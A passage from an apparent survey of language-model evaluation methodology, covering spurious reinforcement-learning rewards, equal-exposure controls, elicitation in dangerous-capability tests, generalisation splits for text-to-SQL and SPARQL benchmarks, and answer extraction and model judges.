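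Shao and colleagues replied that their results held under several prompts. In a follow-up post, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, they also reported that putting meaningless placeholder text in the prompt raised the untrained model's score by 19.4 points, to almost 69%. That was higher than its score with any sensible prompt they tried and within two points of the model trained on random rewards. A score can jump when the prompt changes, even if the new text contains no information, so anyone who tests a written specification should also try a prompt of similar length that doesn't describe the format.

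Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the Qwen models' tendency to write out their reasoning as Python code without running it. Before training, 65% of the answers contained code, and these were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the rest. After training on poor rewards, about 90% contained code. If the accuracy of each kind of answer had stayed the same, this shift would have raised overall accuracy from 49.4% to 57.6%, or about 8 of the 21 points gained with random rewards. Better-formed answers may explain some of the other 13 points.

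Random rewards can strengthen a habit, apparently because of the training algorithm. Oertell, Zhan and colleagues tested GRPO, a widely used algorithm, on a choice between two equally good actions. It drifted towards whichever action the model already preferred, while a simpler algorithm did not. Shao and colleagues give a similar explanation in the February 2026 revision of their paper, and write that gains from such rewards on Qwen models do not reflect genuine improvements in capability.

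Wang and Heckel then applied the equal-exposure control. They first trained every model, whether or not it was already fine-tuned, on one example with a known answer. They then trained it on the benchmark's questions without the answers, rewarding it whenever an answer matched the majority of its own attempts. In the original papers, the fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B led the base model by an average of 27 points. After this training, the lead almost disappeared. A small Llama base model rose from 0.6% to 40.5% on MATH-500, which cut its fine-tuned version's lead from 49.4 points to under 6.

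Some differences between models remain under this method. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had learned from the solutions of a much stronger model, kept its advantage. The method also doesn't seem to work by fitting the particular test questions, since models trained on half of MATH-500 did about equally well on the other half.

Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains come from familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Their control can't fully establish this because it also uses reinforcement learning. If such training improves reasoning, giving it to the base model would also close the gap. The experiment does show that the base models could reach nearly the same scores with very little outside help, which matters when interpreting a score as low as 0.6%.

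Wang and Heckel report that the small model Gemma-3-1B scored 21.9% on a benchmark of hospital diagnoses, which is worse than guessing. A system that reliably answers in the right form should at least match the guessing rate, so a score below it suggests trouble with the format. After the exposure, the model scored 42.3%. The single labelled example mattered. When they left it out for another model, that model learned to give consistent answers by diagnosing appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses.

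### Two scores for one model in two set-ups

The set-up around a model can affect its benchmark score as much as the prompt does. ARC-AGI-3, for example, tests reasoning by placing a system in unfamiliar interactive games and leaving it to work out the rules. A hypothetical model might score 70% in the standard set-up and 100% in one adapted for its developer's models.

The interpretation of the extra 30 points depends on what the adaptation supplied. If it only let the model send its moves in a familiar format, the standard score was too low because the model did not know the standard format. If it let the model keep its reasoning between moves, it supplied memory, which human players also have, and the 100% measures the model with that memory. Hints about how such games work would give away what the test is meant to make the model work out. Adding the components of the adapted set-up one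 at a time would show which ones raised the score, and running other companies' models in it would show whether it helps only that developer's models.

Until someone does this, only scores from the same set-up are comparable. Suppose a rival model scored 80% in the standard set-up. Comparing that with the first model's 100% in the adapted set-up would put the first model 20 points ahead, but in the standard set-up it is 10 points behind.

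### Low scores on tests of dangerous abilities

Evaluators who test for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer networks, have more reason to worry about helping a model too little than too much, though most evaluators have the opposite worry. A developer may release a model because it scored low on such a test. If the model failed only because it wrote its commands in the wrong format, the first user who corrects the format will have access to the dangerous ability.

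Elicitation is evaluators' term for getting a model to show what it can do. METR's *Guidelines for capability elicitation* (2024) distinguishes real failures from spurious ones, which further work on the prompt, the tools or the training could remove. Malformed commands and refusals are typical spurious failures. Evaluators should find and fix them before concluding that the model lacks the ability.

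This changes which kinds of exposure are acceptable. In a comparison of query systems, similar examples spoil the measurement by giving away the solution. In a safety test, similar examples are legitimate if a malicious user could find them, and fine-tuning is legitimate if such a user could fine-tune the model. The small Llama model shows how large the error can be. An evaluator who had stopped at 0.6% would have reported that it could not do competition mathematics, but one solved problem and some unsupervised practice raised its score to 40.5%.

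If the score stays low after all this, evaluators can conclude only that a stated amount of effort failed to bring the ability out. The model may still have the ability, and someone else may find a better method. Evaluators should therefore report how many examples the model received, how much training it had and which failures they fixed along the way.

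## Testing on questions unlike the training set

An evaluator often cannot give two systems equal preparation, because a developer may have fine-tuned one of them on thousands of the benchmark's own questions. The evaluator can still test both systems on questions that differ from those training questions and see how much of the fine-tuned system's lead remains.

### Why a random split rewards repetition

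Benchmark makers usually collect questions with their answers, shuffle them, and set some aside for testing. This gives an in-distribution test set, also called IID (for "independent and identically distributed"). Its questions come from the same source as the training questions, and shuffling can leave near-copies of the same question in both sets.

Suppose the training set for a table of railway stations includes "Which stations on the Red line opened after 1990?" and the test set includes "Which stations on the Blue line opened after 1950?" A fine-tuned system can reuse the query it learned and change two values, which also reproduces the annotator's habits, such as which columns to return. A system that never saw the training set has to work out the query and guess those habits.

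*Improving Text-to-SQL Evaluation Methodology* (Finegan-Dollak et al., 2018) described several SQL benchmarks of the time in which queries from the training set also appeared in the test set. This can happen even when the questions differ, because many English questions can correspond to one SQL query. If every test query also appears in the training set, the task reduces to classification, since a system can choose among queries it already knows instead of writing one.

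In *The Wikidata Query Logs Dataset*, Walter and Bast (2026) measured repetition in Wikidata benchmarks. They replaced every variable, entity, property and value in the stored queries with a placeholder and counted the distinct patterns that remained.

| Benchmark | Stored queries | Distinct patterns | Queries per pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 27,924 | 2 | 13,962 |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 30,152 | 45 | 670 |
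| WikiWebQuestions | 4,316 | 187 | 23 |
| QALD-10 | 806 | 352 | 2.3 |
| QALD-7 | 150 | 68 | 2.2 |
| SPINACH | 293 | 293 | 1 |

A system that knows the 45 patterns of LC-QuAD 2.0 can answer each question by choosing one of them and then searching for the right names to fill it in. Finding those names takes some ability, so a high score is still meaningful. But the score covers only new instances of the 45 patterns, so it doesn't measure how well the system handles other patterns. In SPINACH, whose queries come from a forum where Wikidata users ask for help, no two queries share a pattern.

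In *How Can We Accelerate Progress Towards Human-like Linguistic Generalization?*, Linzen (2020) criticises IID testing more broadly. Fine-tuning a model on one dataset and testing it on other examples from that dataset favours models that learn the dataset's statistical details, whether or not those details hold elsewhere. Linzen wants tests that reward models for generalising as quickly and reliably as people do.

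IID scores are still useful to a company whose customers keep asking the same few kinds of question, because it needs a system that does well on exactly those kinds. A fine-tuned system may be the right purchase, but its score should not be read as evidence of how well it would answer other questions.

### Ways to make the test different

Generalisation means success on items that differ from the training items, so the term is vague unless the difference is specified. *State-of-the-art generalisation research in NLP* (Hupkes, Giulianelli and colleagues, 2022) classifies studies along five dimensions: the reason for the study, the type of generalisation, how the data differ, where the difference comes from, and which stages of training and testing it falls between. The last dimension matters for large language models because a question that is new relative to the fine-tuning data may still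 have been in the pretraining data.

The table gives one example for each common kind of test. The station questions are only illustrations.

| Test | What is new | Training item | Test item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random (IID) split | Only the values | Which Red line stations opened after 1990? | Which Blue line stations opened after 1950? |
| Query split | The structure of the query | Which Red line stations opened after 1990? | How many stations does each line have? |
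| GrailQA, compositional | The combination of known relations | Which stations are on the Red line? Who designed Alder? | Who designed the stations on the Red line? |
| GrailQA, zero-shot | A relation | Who designed Alder? | Which company owns Alder? |
| Unseen identifiers | The code for a person or thing | For which film was Orson Welles the editor? | For which film was Sergei Eisenstein the film editor? |
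| Human paraphrase | The wording | What is the Chinese dynasty that replaced the Yuan dynasty? | Who ruled China once the Yuan had fallen? |
| Different dataset | Questions, annotators and habits | A question written for a benchmark | A request from a help forum |

Finegan-Dollak and colleagues use a query split, in which no SQL query appears in more than one of the training, development and test sets. They first replace specific names and values with variables, so changing "Red" to "Blue" doesn't make a query new. *Confidence Estimation for Error Detection in Text-to-SQL Systems* (2025) masks table and column names as well. A question about stations that opened in 1994 and one about rivers 500 kilometres long then share the template `SELECT ATTRIBUTE FROM TABLE WHERE ATTRIBUTE = NUMERIC`, so they must go into the same set. The Spider benchmark separates whole databases instead, as *Recent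 Advances in Text-to-SQL* (2022) explains, so a model is tested on tables that were not in its training set.

GrailQA, a Freebase benchmark with 64,331 questions, comes from *Beyond I.I.D.* (Gu and colleagues, 2020). It tests three levels of generalization: IID, compositional and zero-shot. At the zero-shot level, each question needs a relation or class that no training question used, whereas "zero-shot" usually means that a system receives no examples of the task. *Knowledge Base Question Answering* (2022) explains that the compositional and zero-shot levels are hard because a system has to find the relevant part of the knowledge graph itself, and it easily becomes fixed on the parts it saw in training. In SQL benchmarks, the relevant tables come with the question.

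### New structures, identifiers and wordings

A fine-tuned model can fail when the structure of a question changes very slightly. In *Conversational Lexicography*, Sennrich and Ahmadi (2025) trained models on more than a million questions about dictionary entries in Wikidata, generated from 189 templates. They then changed questions such as "What is the gender of 'Apfel' in German?" to "Is the gender of 'Apfel' in German feminine?", which requires an `ASK` query instead of a `SELECT` query. GPT-2, trained from scratch, fell from 90% correct to 0%, and a fine-tuned Phi-1.5 fell from 86% to 0%. GPT-3.5 Turbo, which had only seen examples in its prompt, fell from 87% to 41%.

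A scorer might have rejected useful answers here, since a list query that returns "feminine" would tell the user what they wanted to know. But the outputs Sennrich and Ahmadi looked at also included real failures, with GPT-2 producing strings of random words and Phi-1.5 often writing valid code that made no sense.

A test on unseen identifiers can measure something quite different from query writing. Wikidata's code for Sergei Eisenstein is Q8003, which nobody can work out from the name. In *Reducing Hallucinations in Language Model-based SPARQL Query Generation Using Post-Generation Memory Retrieval*, Sharma, Pal and Zouaq (2025) built a split of LC-QuAD 2.0 in which every test query needs at least one identifier absent from the training set. They compared the F1 scores of models that write identifiers from memory with those of models that write a name and a description, which a separate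 program, PGMR, then uses to look up the identifier.

| Model | Identifiers | Original split | Unseen-identifier split |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-Small, fine-tuned | From memory | 44.8 | 22.7 |
| T5-Small, fine-tuned | Looked up | 86.8 | 82.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | From memory | 19.9 | 22.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned | Looked up | 88.7 | 84.5 |
| GPT-4o, 25 examples in the prompt | From memory | 17.3 | 17.3 |
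| GPT-4o, 25 examples in the prompt | Looked up | 62.2 | 69.1 |

T5-Small's score fell by half when it had to recall identifiers from memory, but by less than five points when it could look them up. Most of the drop therefore came from failing to recall identifiers. The lookup was fairly easy because the index held only identifiers from the dataset, but in a separate test on Llama, a ninefold larger index lowered the score on a stricter measure by only about 4%.

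Llama's and GPT-4o's scores don't drop without the lookup, but this isn't evidence that the models generalise, because their scores were already low. Even on the original split, Llama got all of a query's entity identifiers right only 1.5% of the time. Its F1 of about 20 must come mostly from elsewhere, perhaps from yes/no questions that it got right by chance.

The two splits have different test questions, so a change in score could mean that one set is harder. The bottom row of the table gives a rough measure of the difference in difficulty, because GPT-4o had seen only 25 examples and both sets were nearly equally new to it. Its score with the lookup was almost seven points higher on the new test questions, which suggests that they are no harder than the old ones.

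Paraphrase tests are the cleanest of these comparisons, because the stored query stays the same. Each question in LC-QuAD 2.0 has a template wording and a human rewording. Diallo and Zouaq (2025), in *FRASE*, fine-tuned Phi-4, a model with 14 billion parameters, on the template wordings. It scored an F1 of 46 on new template questions and 27 on their rewordings. (They report two different accuracies for the rewordings, 21% and 14%, so F1 is the safer figure.)

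Unfamiliar wording probably explains only part of the 19-point drop. A Phi-4 trained on the reworded questions scored 32 on them, recovering 5 of the 19 points, and one trained on both versions of every question scored 40, recovering 13. The remaining gap may exist because the rewordings are harder to interpret, or because some of them lost a detail that the stored query depends on.

Diallo and Zouaq raised the score further, to 50, by adding labels that describe the event in each question and who takes part in it. But they chose the labels by looking at the relations in the reference query, so the labels revealed part of the answer.

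Diallo and Zouaq also tested unseen structures, training on 24 of LC-QuAD's templates and testing on 6 others. Phi-4's F1 rose from 46 to 50. The templates' unfamiliarity is unlikely to have caused the rise. The test queries were now more than twice as long as the training queries, and Diallo and Zouaq suggest that the model wrote shorter queries with fewer mistakes. The six templates may also happen to suit the model. Testing a second model on the same questions, with the six templates included in its training, would have shown how much their unfamiliarity lowered the score.

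### GRISP against GRASP

Walter and Bast's two systems provide a much larger contrast. GRASP explores a knowledge graph step by step, can revise its query based on the results, and was not trained on any of the benchmarks. GRISP uses a small model, Qwen2.5 7B, which they fine-tuned separately for each benchmark.

GRISP first writes a skeleton, which is a query with ordinary words in place of identifiers. For "Where was the director of Pulp Fiction born?", the skeleton links Pulp Fiction to a director and that director to a place of birth. GRISP then searches Wikidata for each name and fills in the identifiers. If a skeleton fails, GRISP can try another, but it cannot revise a skeleton.

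The last column comes from Walter and Bast's earlier tests of GRASP with the same small model that GRISP uses.

| Benchmark | Knowledge graph | Training questions for GRISP | GRISP, 7B | GRASP, GPT-4.1 | GRASP, 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ComplexWebQuestions | Freebase | 27,639 | 82.1 | 47.0 | not tested |
| WebQuestionsSP | Freebase | 3,453 | 79.7 | 52.1 | 24.1 |
| WikiWebQuestions | Wikidata | 2,431 | 80.4 | 75.4 | 37.0 |
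| QALD-7 | Wikidata | 100 | 45.3 | 76.4 | not tested |
| QALD-10 | Wikidata | 412 | 38.9 | 71.9 | 39.3 |
| SPINACH | Wikidata | None of its own | 33.9 | 43.9 | not tested |

GRISP, a small fine-tuned model, outscores GPT-4.1 on the first three benchmarks but trails it on the other three, so someone who saw only the first three would conclude that GRISP writes better queries. Two of the six differences are uncertain, because each score comes from at most 200 questions. If the scores are treated as separate samples, the margin of error is up to 8 points for GRISP's 5-point lead on WikiWebQuestions and about 11 points for its 10-point deficit on SPINACH. The other four gaps are too large to be due to chance.

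Much of the difference in scores comes from the strength of the language model. With Qwen2.5 7B, GRASP scores 39.3 on QALD-10, practically the same as GRISP. GPT-4.1 does better there because it is a far larger model, and current models might do better still. On WikiWebQuestions, GRISP scores more than twice as high as GRASP with the same small model. Some of that gap comes from GRISP's method, which suits small models better, but GRISP uses the same method on QALD-10 and has no lead there.

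The knowledge graph also affects GRISP's lead. WebQuestionsSP, which uses Freebase, and its Wikidata version, WikiWebQuestions, have similar questions. GRISP scores about 80 on both, while GRASP with GPT-4.1 rises from 52.1 to 75.4, so GRISP's lead shrinks from 27.6 points to 5. Most of the lead on WebQuestionsSP seems to come from something specific to the Freebase version, either the way Freebase stores facts or the habits of the people who wrote its queries. This can't explain why GRISP falls behind on QALD, which also uses Wikidata.

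Harder queries are a good explanation only for SPINACH. Its queries combine 4.6 facts on average, compared with 1.2 for WikiWebQuestions and 1.5 to 1.7 for the QALD sets, and 87% of them use advanced features of the query language. GRASP scores 43.9 on SPINACH but between 71.9 and 76.4 on WikiWebQuestions and both QALD sets, so the QALD questions can't be much harder in general than those in WikiWebQuestions. They may still be harder for a system that cannot revise its skeletons, which is part of Walter and Bast's explanation.

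### More training data, or more varied data

The remaining explanation is the small training sets of the two QALD benchmarks. An evaluator can test this by training the same system on more data from elsewhere, as Walter and Bast did with the Wikidata Query Logs.

The logs contain queries that people sent to Wikidata's public query service in 2017 and 2018. Wikidata had removed comments, longer text and variable names to protect privacy, so many queries returned nothing. A language model with access to Wikidata repaired each query and wrote questions to match it. The resulting dataset has 335,450 queries with questions and almost 126,000 distinct patterns.

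Trained only on these logs, GRISP scored 63.4 on QALD-7 and 53.8 on QALD-10. That is 18.1 and 14.2 points more than when it trained on QALD's own questions. The change closes more than half of the gap to GRASP with GPT-4.1 on QALD-7 and over 40% of it on QALD-10. (The paper on the logs reports 70.1 and 49.9, using an earlier version of GRISP and a more lenient rule for yes/no questions.)

Variety seems to matter more than quantity. For that paper, Walter and Bast also trained GRISP on about 45,000 questions from all the older Wikidata benchmarks combined, including QALD's own training sets. It scored 61.6 on QALD-7, 32.4 on QALD-10 and 4.1 on SPINACH. When trained on 10,000 random items from the logs, it scored 65.5, 45.0 and 30.0 on the same benchmarks. Most of the 45,000 questions came from SimpleQuestions and LC-QuAD 2.0, which have 47 patterns between them.

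In another experiment, Walter and Bast gave GRISP the skeleton of the reference query, so it only had to search for identifiers. Its score rose from 39.6 to 86.9 on the full QALD-10 test set, and from 84.9 to 98.2 on the WikiWebQuestions development set. Most of the loss on QALD-10 therefore came from writing the skeleton. Choosing better among the skeletons GRISP had already written would hardly have helped, since the score rose by only 4 points when Walter and Bast used the reference answers to pick a good query from the top three skeletons.

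But the reference skeleton contains both the correct logic of the query and the annotator's habits, such as a row limit or a preference for one of two similar properties. The experiment doesn't show which of these GRISP lacked.

GRASP's score helps separate the effect of dataset conventions from that of capability. GRASP could not learn QALD-10's conventions from the benchmark's training set, yet it scored 71.9 with GPT-4.1, so hidden conventions can account for at most about 28 lost points. GRISP did have the training set and lost 61 points. Most of that loss therefore reflects a real failure to write the right query.

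That argument would fail if GPT-4.1 had memorised QALD's answers. *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs* (Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues, 2025) tested 11 open models for memorisation on QALD-9-plus, an older set in the same series. Given the question alone, the best model, Mistral-Large, answered 30 of 471 questions correctly, so it had evidently not memorised the stored queries in a form it could reproduce.

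Gashkov and colleagues next listed the identifiers in the prompt ("wd:Q40984 is Skype"), and Mistral-Large answered 61% of the questions correctly. When they replaced these with invented identifiers ("kg:6211 is Skype") and no longer mentioned Wikidata, it answered 46% correctly. Some models wrote real Wikidata identifiers anyway. The researchers take this as a sign that models depend on memorised data. Part of the 15-point drop may instead come from removing the mention of Wikidata, since without it a model can't apply what it has learned about how Wikidata arranges facts. They did not test GPT-4.1, so some doubt remains about its QALD scores.

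### Where the older benchmarks reward their own habits

GRISP does not do well everywhere after training on the logs, though it should if the logs are better training data. Walter and Bast compared a version trained on the older benchmarks with one trained on the logs. They also showed GPT-4.1 mini both versions' queries and results, without the reference, and asked it which was better.

| Test set | Trained on older benchmarks | Trained on logs | Judge preferred older | Judge preferred logs |
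|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQuestions | 90.5 | 41.4 | 28.1% | 46.9% |
| LC-QuAD 2.0 | 73.3 | 42.6 | 30.9% | 36.1% |
| WikiWebQuestions | 78.2 | 54.5 | 33.1% | 51.1% |
| QALD-10 | 32.4 | 49.9 | 15.7% | 55.6% |
| SPINACH | 4.1 | 29.4 | 3.0% | 72.1% |

On the first three test sets, the version trained on the logs scores 24 to 49 points lower, yet the judge prefers its queries. These three benchmarks also have the most repetitive queries. Walter and Bast conclude that the benchmarks reward dataset conventions that a system can learn only from their training sets, and that nobody should use them to measure natural generalisation. A third version, trained on both the logs and the older benchmarks, scores 90.4, 70.6 and 78.1, so training on the logs did not damage the model.

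The conclusion is probably right in direction but too strong. GRASP also had no access to those training sets. With GPT-4.1, it scored 75.4 on WikiWebQuestions, and a version with a self-review step scored 67.6 on SimpleQuestions and 62.1 on LC-QuAD 2.0, although only on 50 questions each. Hidden conventions can have lowered GRASP's score on WikiWebQuestions by at most 25 points. The version of GRISP trained on the logs lost about 46 points there, so at least 21 of those points need another explanation.

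GRISP's small model may simply make more mistakes, or it may have learned conventions specific to the logs. About 27% of the queries in the logs limit or skip rows, compared with 3.5% in WikiWebQuestions and none in SimpleQuestions. A model that has learned to add limits will lose answers on a benchmark that requires complete lists. Walter and Bast have released the outputs, so anyone could count how often this happened.

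The judge's preferences are weaker evidence than the scores they are meant to correct. A preferred query may still be wrong. On LC-QuAD 2.0, the difference is also only 5 points, and a third of the comparisons are ties.

One result from Walter and Bast's tests of GRASP fits their view. When they replaced GPT-4.1 with o4-mini, a model trained to reason at length, the score on QALD-10 rose from 72.5 to 82.3, while the score on WikiWebQuestions fell from 75.3 to 65.2. One would expect this if QALD-10 depends more on reasoning and WikiWebQuestions more on matching an annotator's choices. But o4-mini answered only 100 questions from each benchmark, so chance could explain much of either change.

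### Separating lost ability from new conventions

When the new test comes from the same dataset as the training questions, the annotators and most of their habits stay the same. If a fine-tuned system's score drops on a split by structure, identifier or wording, and the new questions are no harder, the system has failed to apply what it learned to them. It may still have learned more than patterns. T5-Small, for example, could write good queries for entities it had never seen, as long as something else supplied the identifiers.

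A different dataset also has different annotators, so a drop in score may reflect both weaker ability and unfamiliarity with the new annotators' conventions. Changing the required answer format, as in the test with yes/no questions, can cause the same problem within one dataset. Four checks help separate these two causes.

1. Run a system that has trained on neither dataset on both test sets. If its score drops as well, the new questions may be harder, or their scoring less forgiving.
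2. Fine-tune a copy of the model on the new dataset's own training questions and test it again. This shows how high the model can score once both the content and the habits are familiar.
3. Retest the original model with a written specification of the new dataset's output conventions. Whatever it regains was probably lost to format.
4. Audit a sample of the failures and count the false rejections.

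The second check is easy to misread on its own. GRISP scored 6.8 on the query logs after training on the older benchmarks, and 57.6 after training on the logs themselves. Training on the logs introduces new query structures, properties and conventions all at once, so the 51-point difference doesn't show how much each contributed.

When an untrained system loses to a fine-tuned one, the most informative next test is a dataset on which neither has trained. SPINACH and QAWiki (518 questions that Wikidata users maintain) have no training sets, so developers cannot fine-tune on them in the usual way. Their reference queries also follow conventions, which some systems will match by luck. But if the fine-tuned system's lead disappears on both datasets, the original gap was mostly a product of the benchmark it had trained on.

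## Judging correctness instead of matching a reference answer

Most of the checks described so far compare an output with a stored answer. An evaluator can instead have a person or a language model decide whether the output is right, whatever its form. The resulting score is usually called judged correctness. This method gives credit for correct answers that strict matching marks wrong, but the judge also makes mistakes, which can introduce more error than the method removes.

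Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) point out in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that string-matching rules are brittle and err in both directions. In their example, the stored answer is "Federal Bureau of Investigation" and a system writes "the FBI". A rule that searches the output for the stored words would reject "the FBI" and accept "it was not the Federal Bureau of Investigation".

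### Designing the judgement

Human grading is slow. Chandak, Goel and colleagues found in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) that people needed more than a minute to grade each response, even with the reference answer in front of them. A language model can grade thousands of outputs cheaply, so most evaluators use one. According to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most of them then treat its verdicts as true or apply rough fixes, such as varying the prompt, without modelling how often the judge is wrong.

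The evaluator also decides whether the judge sees the reference answer. A judge who sees it needs to decide only whether the two answers mean the same thing. Without it, the judge must work out whether the answer is right, which can be as hard as answering the question. The reference helps less when many different answers are correct. For example, if a task asks for any network that contains a loop, checking the output for a loop is much easier than comparing it with one stored network.

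*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) describes judges that choose the better of two answers and judges that score a single answer. A preference between two answers doesn't establish that either is correct, and single scores tend to shift when the judge model changes. More recent designs replace the overall score with a list of yes/no questions, so readers can trace a low score to the check that failed.

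Judges and string rules can also work together. *KnowledgeBerg* (Zhang, Meng and colleagues, 2026) asks models to list every member of a fixed set, such as the 88 official constellations. A program first standardises capitals, spacing and punctuation and accepts exact matches. Only the remaining items go to a model judge, which must accept aliases and translations and reject items that are merely related or that it is unsure about. Each reference item can match only one item in the output, so a system gains nothing by naming the same constellation twice.

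This order takes little compute and prevents the judge from rejecting an exact match. On the remaining items, the judge can still inflate the score by accepting wrong ones or lower it by rejecting valid aliases. Even with aliases allowed, the eleven open models that Zhang and colleagues tested had F1 scores between 5.3 and 36.9, so differences in naming are probably not the main reason for those low scores. The researchers also read 100 random errors by Gemini 3 Flash on the benchmark's multiple-choice questions and attributed only 3 to parsing or format.

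### Extracting answers from free text

When a model explains its reasoning before it answers, the scorer has to find the answer in the text, and most benchmarks do this by matching a pattern. Hugging Face's Open LLM Leaderboard looked for a sentence of the form "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct." A program then converted the answer into a mathematical expression and compared it with the reference answer. *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025), also from Hugging Face, shows that correct answers failed at each step. Some models put the answer in a different sentence or drew a box around it. The converter could not read "100%" or an interval, and the comparison treated 1/3 and 0.333333 as different.

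Hugging Face replaced the scorer with a more flexible one, Math-Verify, and rescored all 3,751 models on 1,324 difficult problems. On average, models were credited with 61 more correct answers, a gain of 4.66 percentage points. Scores for Qwen models more than doubled, and those for DeepSeek models almost tripled. DeepSeek models usually boxed their answers, which the old scorer could not extract.

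The prompts contained five solved examples in the required format, so showing a model the format does not guarantee that it will use it. When ChuckMcSneed asked about one model's strangely low score in *Re-evaluate Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct*, the leaderboard's team replied that answers in another format did not count even if they were mathematically correct.

The problem goes well beyond mathematics. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 open models on 15 tasks and prompted each model to end with "Final answer:" followed by its answer. They scored the outputs with pattern-based extraction and compared the results with labels from a large model that was given the question, the output and the reference. To check the labels, they collected 3,212 human annotations, which matched the labels 97.5% of the time.

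The table gives the pattern-based score minus the labelled accuracy, in percentage points, for some of the 13 models with detailed results.

| Model | Multiple choice | Questions about a passage | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | −23.3 | −21.0 | −5.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | −1.1 | −18.4 | −30.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | +0.1 | −28.7 | −10.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | −3.2 | −20.2 | −12.0 |
| Qwen 3 32B | −23.8 | −25.1 | −10.3 |
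| Average of all 13 | −8.6 | −23.1 | −12.5 |

No single correction would fix these scores, because the size of the error depends on both the model and the task. Llama 3 70B loses 30 points in mathematics and one point in multiple choice, while the 8B model from the same family does the reverse. On multiple choice, the error lowers Qwen 3 32B by almost 18 places among the 36 models.

The causes differ too. In mathematics, Llama 3 70B lost 30.4 points, 29.0 of them because the program could not find its answers. On passage questions, Gemma 3 27B nearly always followed the format, and its whole loss came from the comparison with the reference. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues found that such losses often occur because the scorer measures overlap with a short reference, which penalises wordy answers.

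They then trained a small model with 210 million parameters to do the judging. On the MATH benchmark, it agreed with the labels on 93.7% of outputs, compared with 73.3% for the pattern-based scorer. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers, the figures were 92.5% and 91.6%, so a judge adds little where answers have only one natural form. A judge can also do far worse than a pattern-based scorer. JudgeLM-33B, a larger model built for grading, agreed with the labels on only 44.3% of outputs for the school mathematics benchmark GSM8K, compared with 94.4% for the pattern-based scorer.

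### With and without the reference answer

Chandak, Goel and their colleagues measured how much the reference answer helps a judge. They used one model's answers to the hardest MATH problems and treated a rule-based checker's verdicts as correct. They measured the judge's agreement with the checker using Scott's pi, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

| Scoring method | Agreement |
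|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 compares the answer with the reference | 0.98 |
| Qwen3 1.7B compares the answer with the reference | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek V3 judges without the reference | 0.72 |
| The model chooses among listed answers instead | 0.26 |

Qwen3 1.7B with the reference answer was a much better judge than DeepSeek V3 without it, though DeepSeek V3 has about 400 times as many parameters. Chandak and colleagues, who call judging with a reference "answer matching", found the same pattern on two multiple-choice benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and GPQA-Diamond, after removing the answer options and having people grade 800 free-form responses on each. Recent models with the reference agreed with a human grader about as well as a second human grader did.

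Multiple choice did badly mostly because models could get credit for answers they could not produce themselves. Chandak and colleagues fine-tuned a model to answer MMLU-Pro from the options alone, without the questions, and it scored 41%, where guessing gives about 10%. When they removed the options from GPQA-Diamond, scores fell by more than 20 points. Unlike the format errors above, this one had raised the scores.

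Answer matching requires a question with one correct answer, apart from differences in wording. Many multiple-choice questions are too vague without their options, and removing those questions cut the benchmarks by more than half. The remaining questions leaned towards science and mathematics, so scores on them no longer describe performance on the original benchmarks. Answer matching also doesn't suit translation, summaries, proofs or code, where good outputs can differ completely from the reference.

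### Text from knowledge graphs

When a task is to describe data in sentences, a correct answer can be worded differently from the reference. *An Empirical Study of Recent Large Language Models* (Priyanka, Delbru et al., 2026) compares systems that turn facts from a knowledge graph into English. The input might be the fact that the language of Austria is Austrian German, for which one reference sentence is "In Austria, the language is Austrian German." GPT-5 mini wrote "Austrian German is a language spoken in Austria", which conveys the same fact but shares few word sequences with the reference.

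The traditional metric, BLEU, measures how many of an output's short word sequences also occur in the references, so a system scores higher when it phrases facts as the dataset's annotators did. On the WebNLG17 benchmark, T5-large, an older model that Priyanka and colleagues fine-tuned on the benchmark's training set, had a BLEU score of 58.57. GPT-5 mini, with three similar training examples in its prompt, scored 51.94. On BLEURT, a metric trained to imitate human ratings, the two scored almost the same, at 0.820 and 0.814.

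Two model judges, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3-Flash, then compared each output with the input facts, without seeing the references. They answered three yes/no questions:

1. Do the input facts support everything in the text?
2. Are all names and values right?
3. Are the relations right, without reversal or contradiction?

An output counts as unfaithful if the answer to any of the questions is no.

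| System | BLEU | Unfaithful, DeepSeek | Unfaithful, GLM | Unfaithful, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5-large, fine-tuned | 58.57 | 17.5% | 12.1% | 14 of 110 |
| T5-Gemma2, fine-tuned | 55.43 | 23.2% | 16.4% | not labelled |
| Nemotron-3-Ultra, prompted | 55.51 | 8.5% | 3.5% | 9 of 110 |
| Gemma-4-31B, prompted | 53.74 | 4.5% | 2.4% | not labelled |
| Granite-4.2-30B, prompted | 52.86 | 9.7% | 5.3% | not labelled |
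| GPT-5 mini, prompted | 51.94 | 9.2% | 3.4% | not labelled |

The judges found failures in 12% to 23% of the fine-tuned systems' outputs and in 2% to 10% of the prompted systems' outputs. T5-large had the best BLEU score but more failures than any prompted system. Taken alone, these results would suggest that BLEU ranks the systems almost backwards and that prompted models are much more faithful.

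The human labels support only part of that conclusion. One researcher labelled the outputs of T5-large and Nemotron-3-Ultra for the same 110 inputs, and another reviewed the disputed cases. They found 14 unfaithful outputs from T5-large and 9 from Nemotron, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.36). But the sample is too small to show that the rates are equal, with 95% Wilson intervals of 8% to 20% for T5-large and 4% to 15% for Nemotron.

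The models differed more clearly in how they failed. T5-large garbled names or got relations wrong in 10 outputs and made 3 unsupported additions, which are plausible details that the input did not contain. All of Nemotron's failures were unsupported additions. DeepSeek caught every garbled name and wrong relation, but the two judges together flagged only 1 of the 12 additions.

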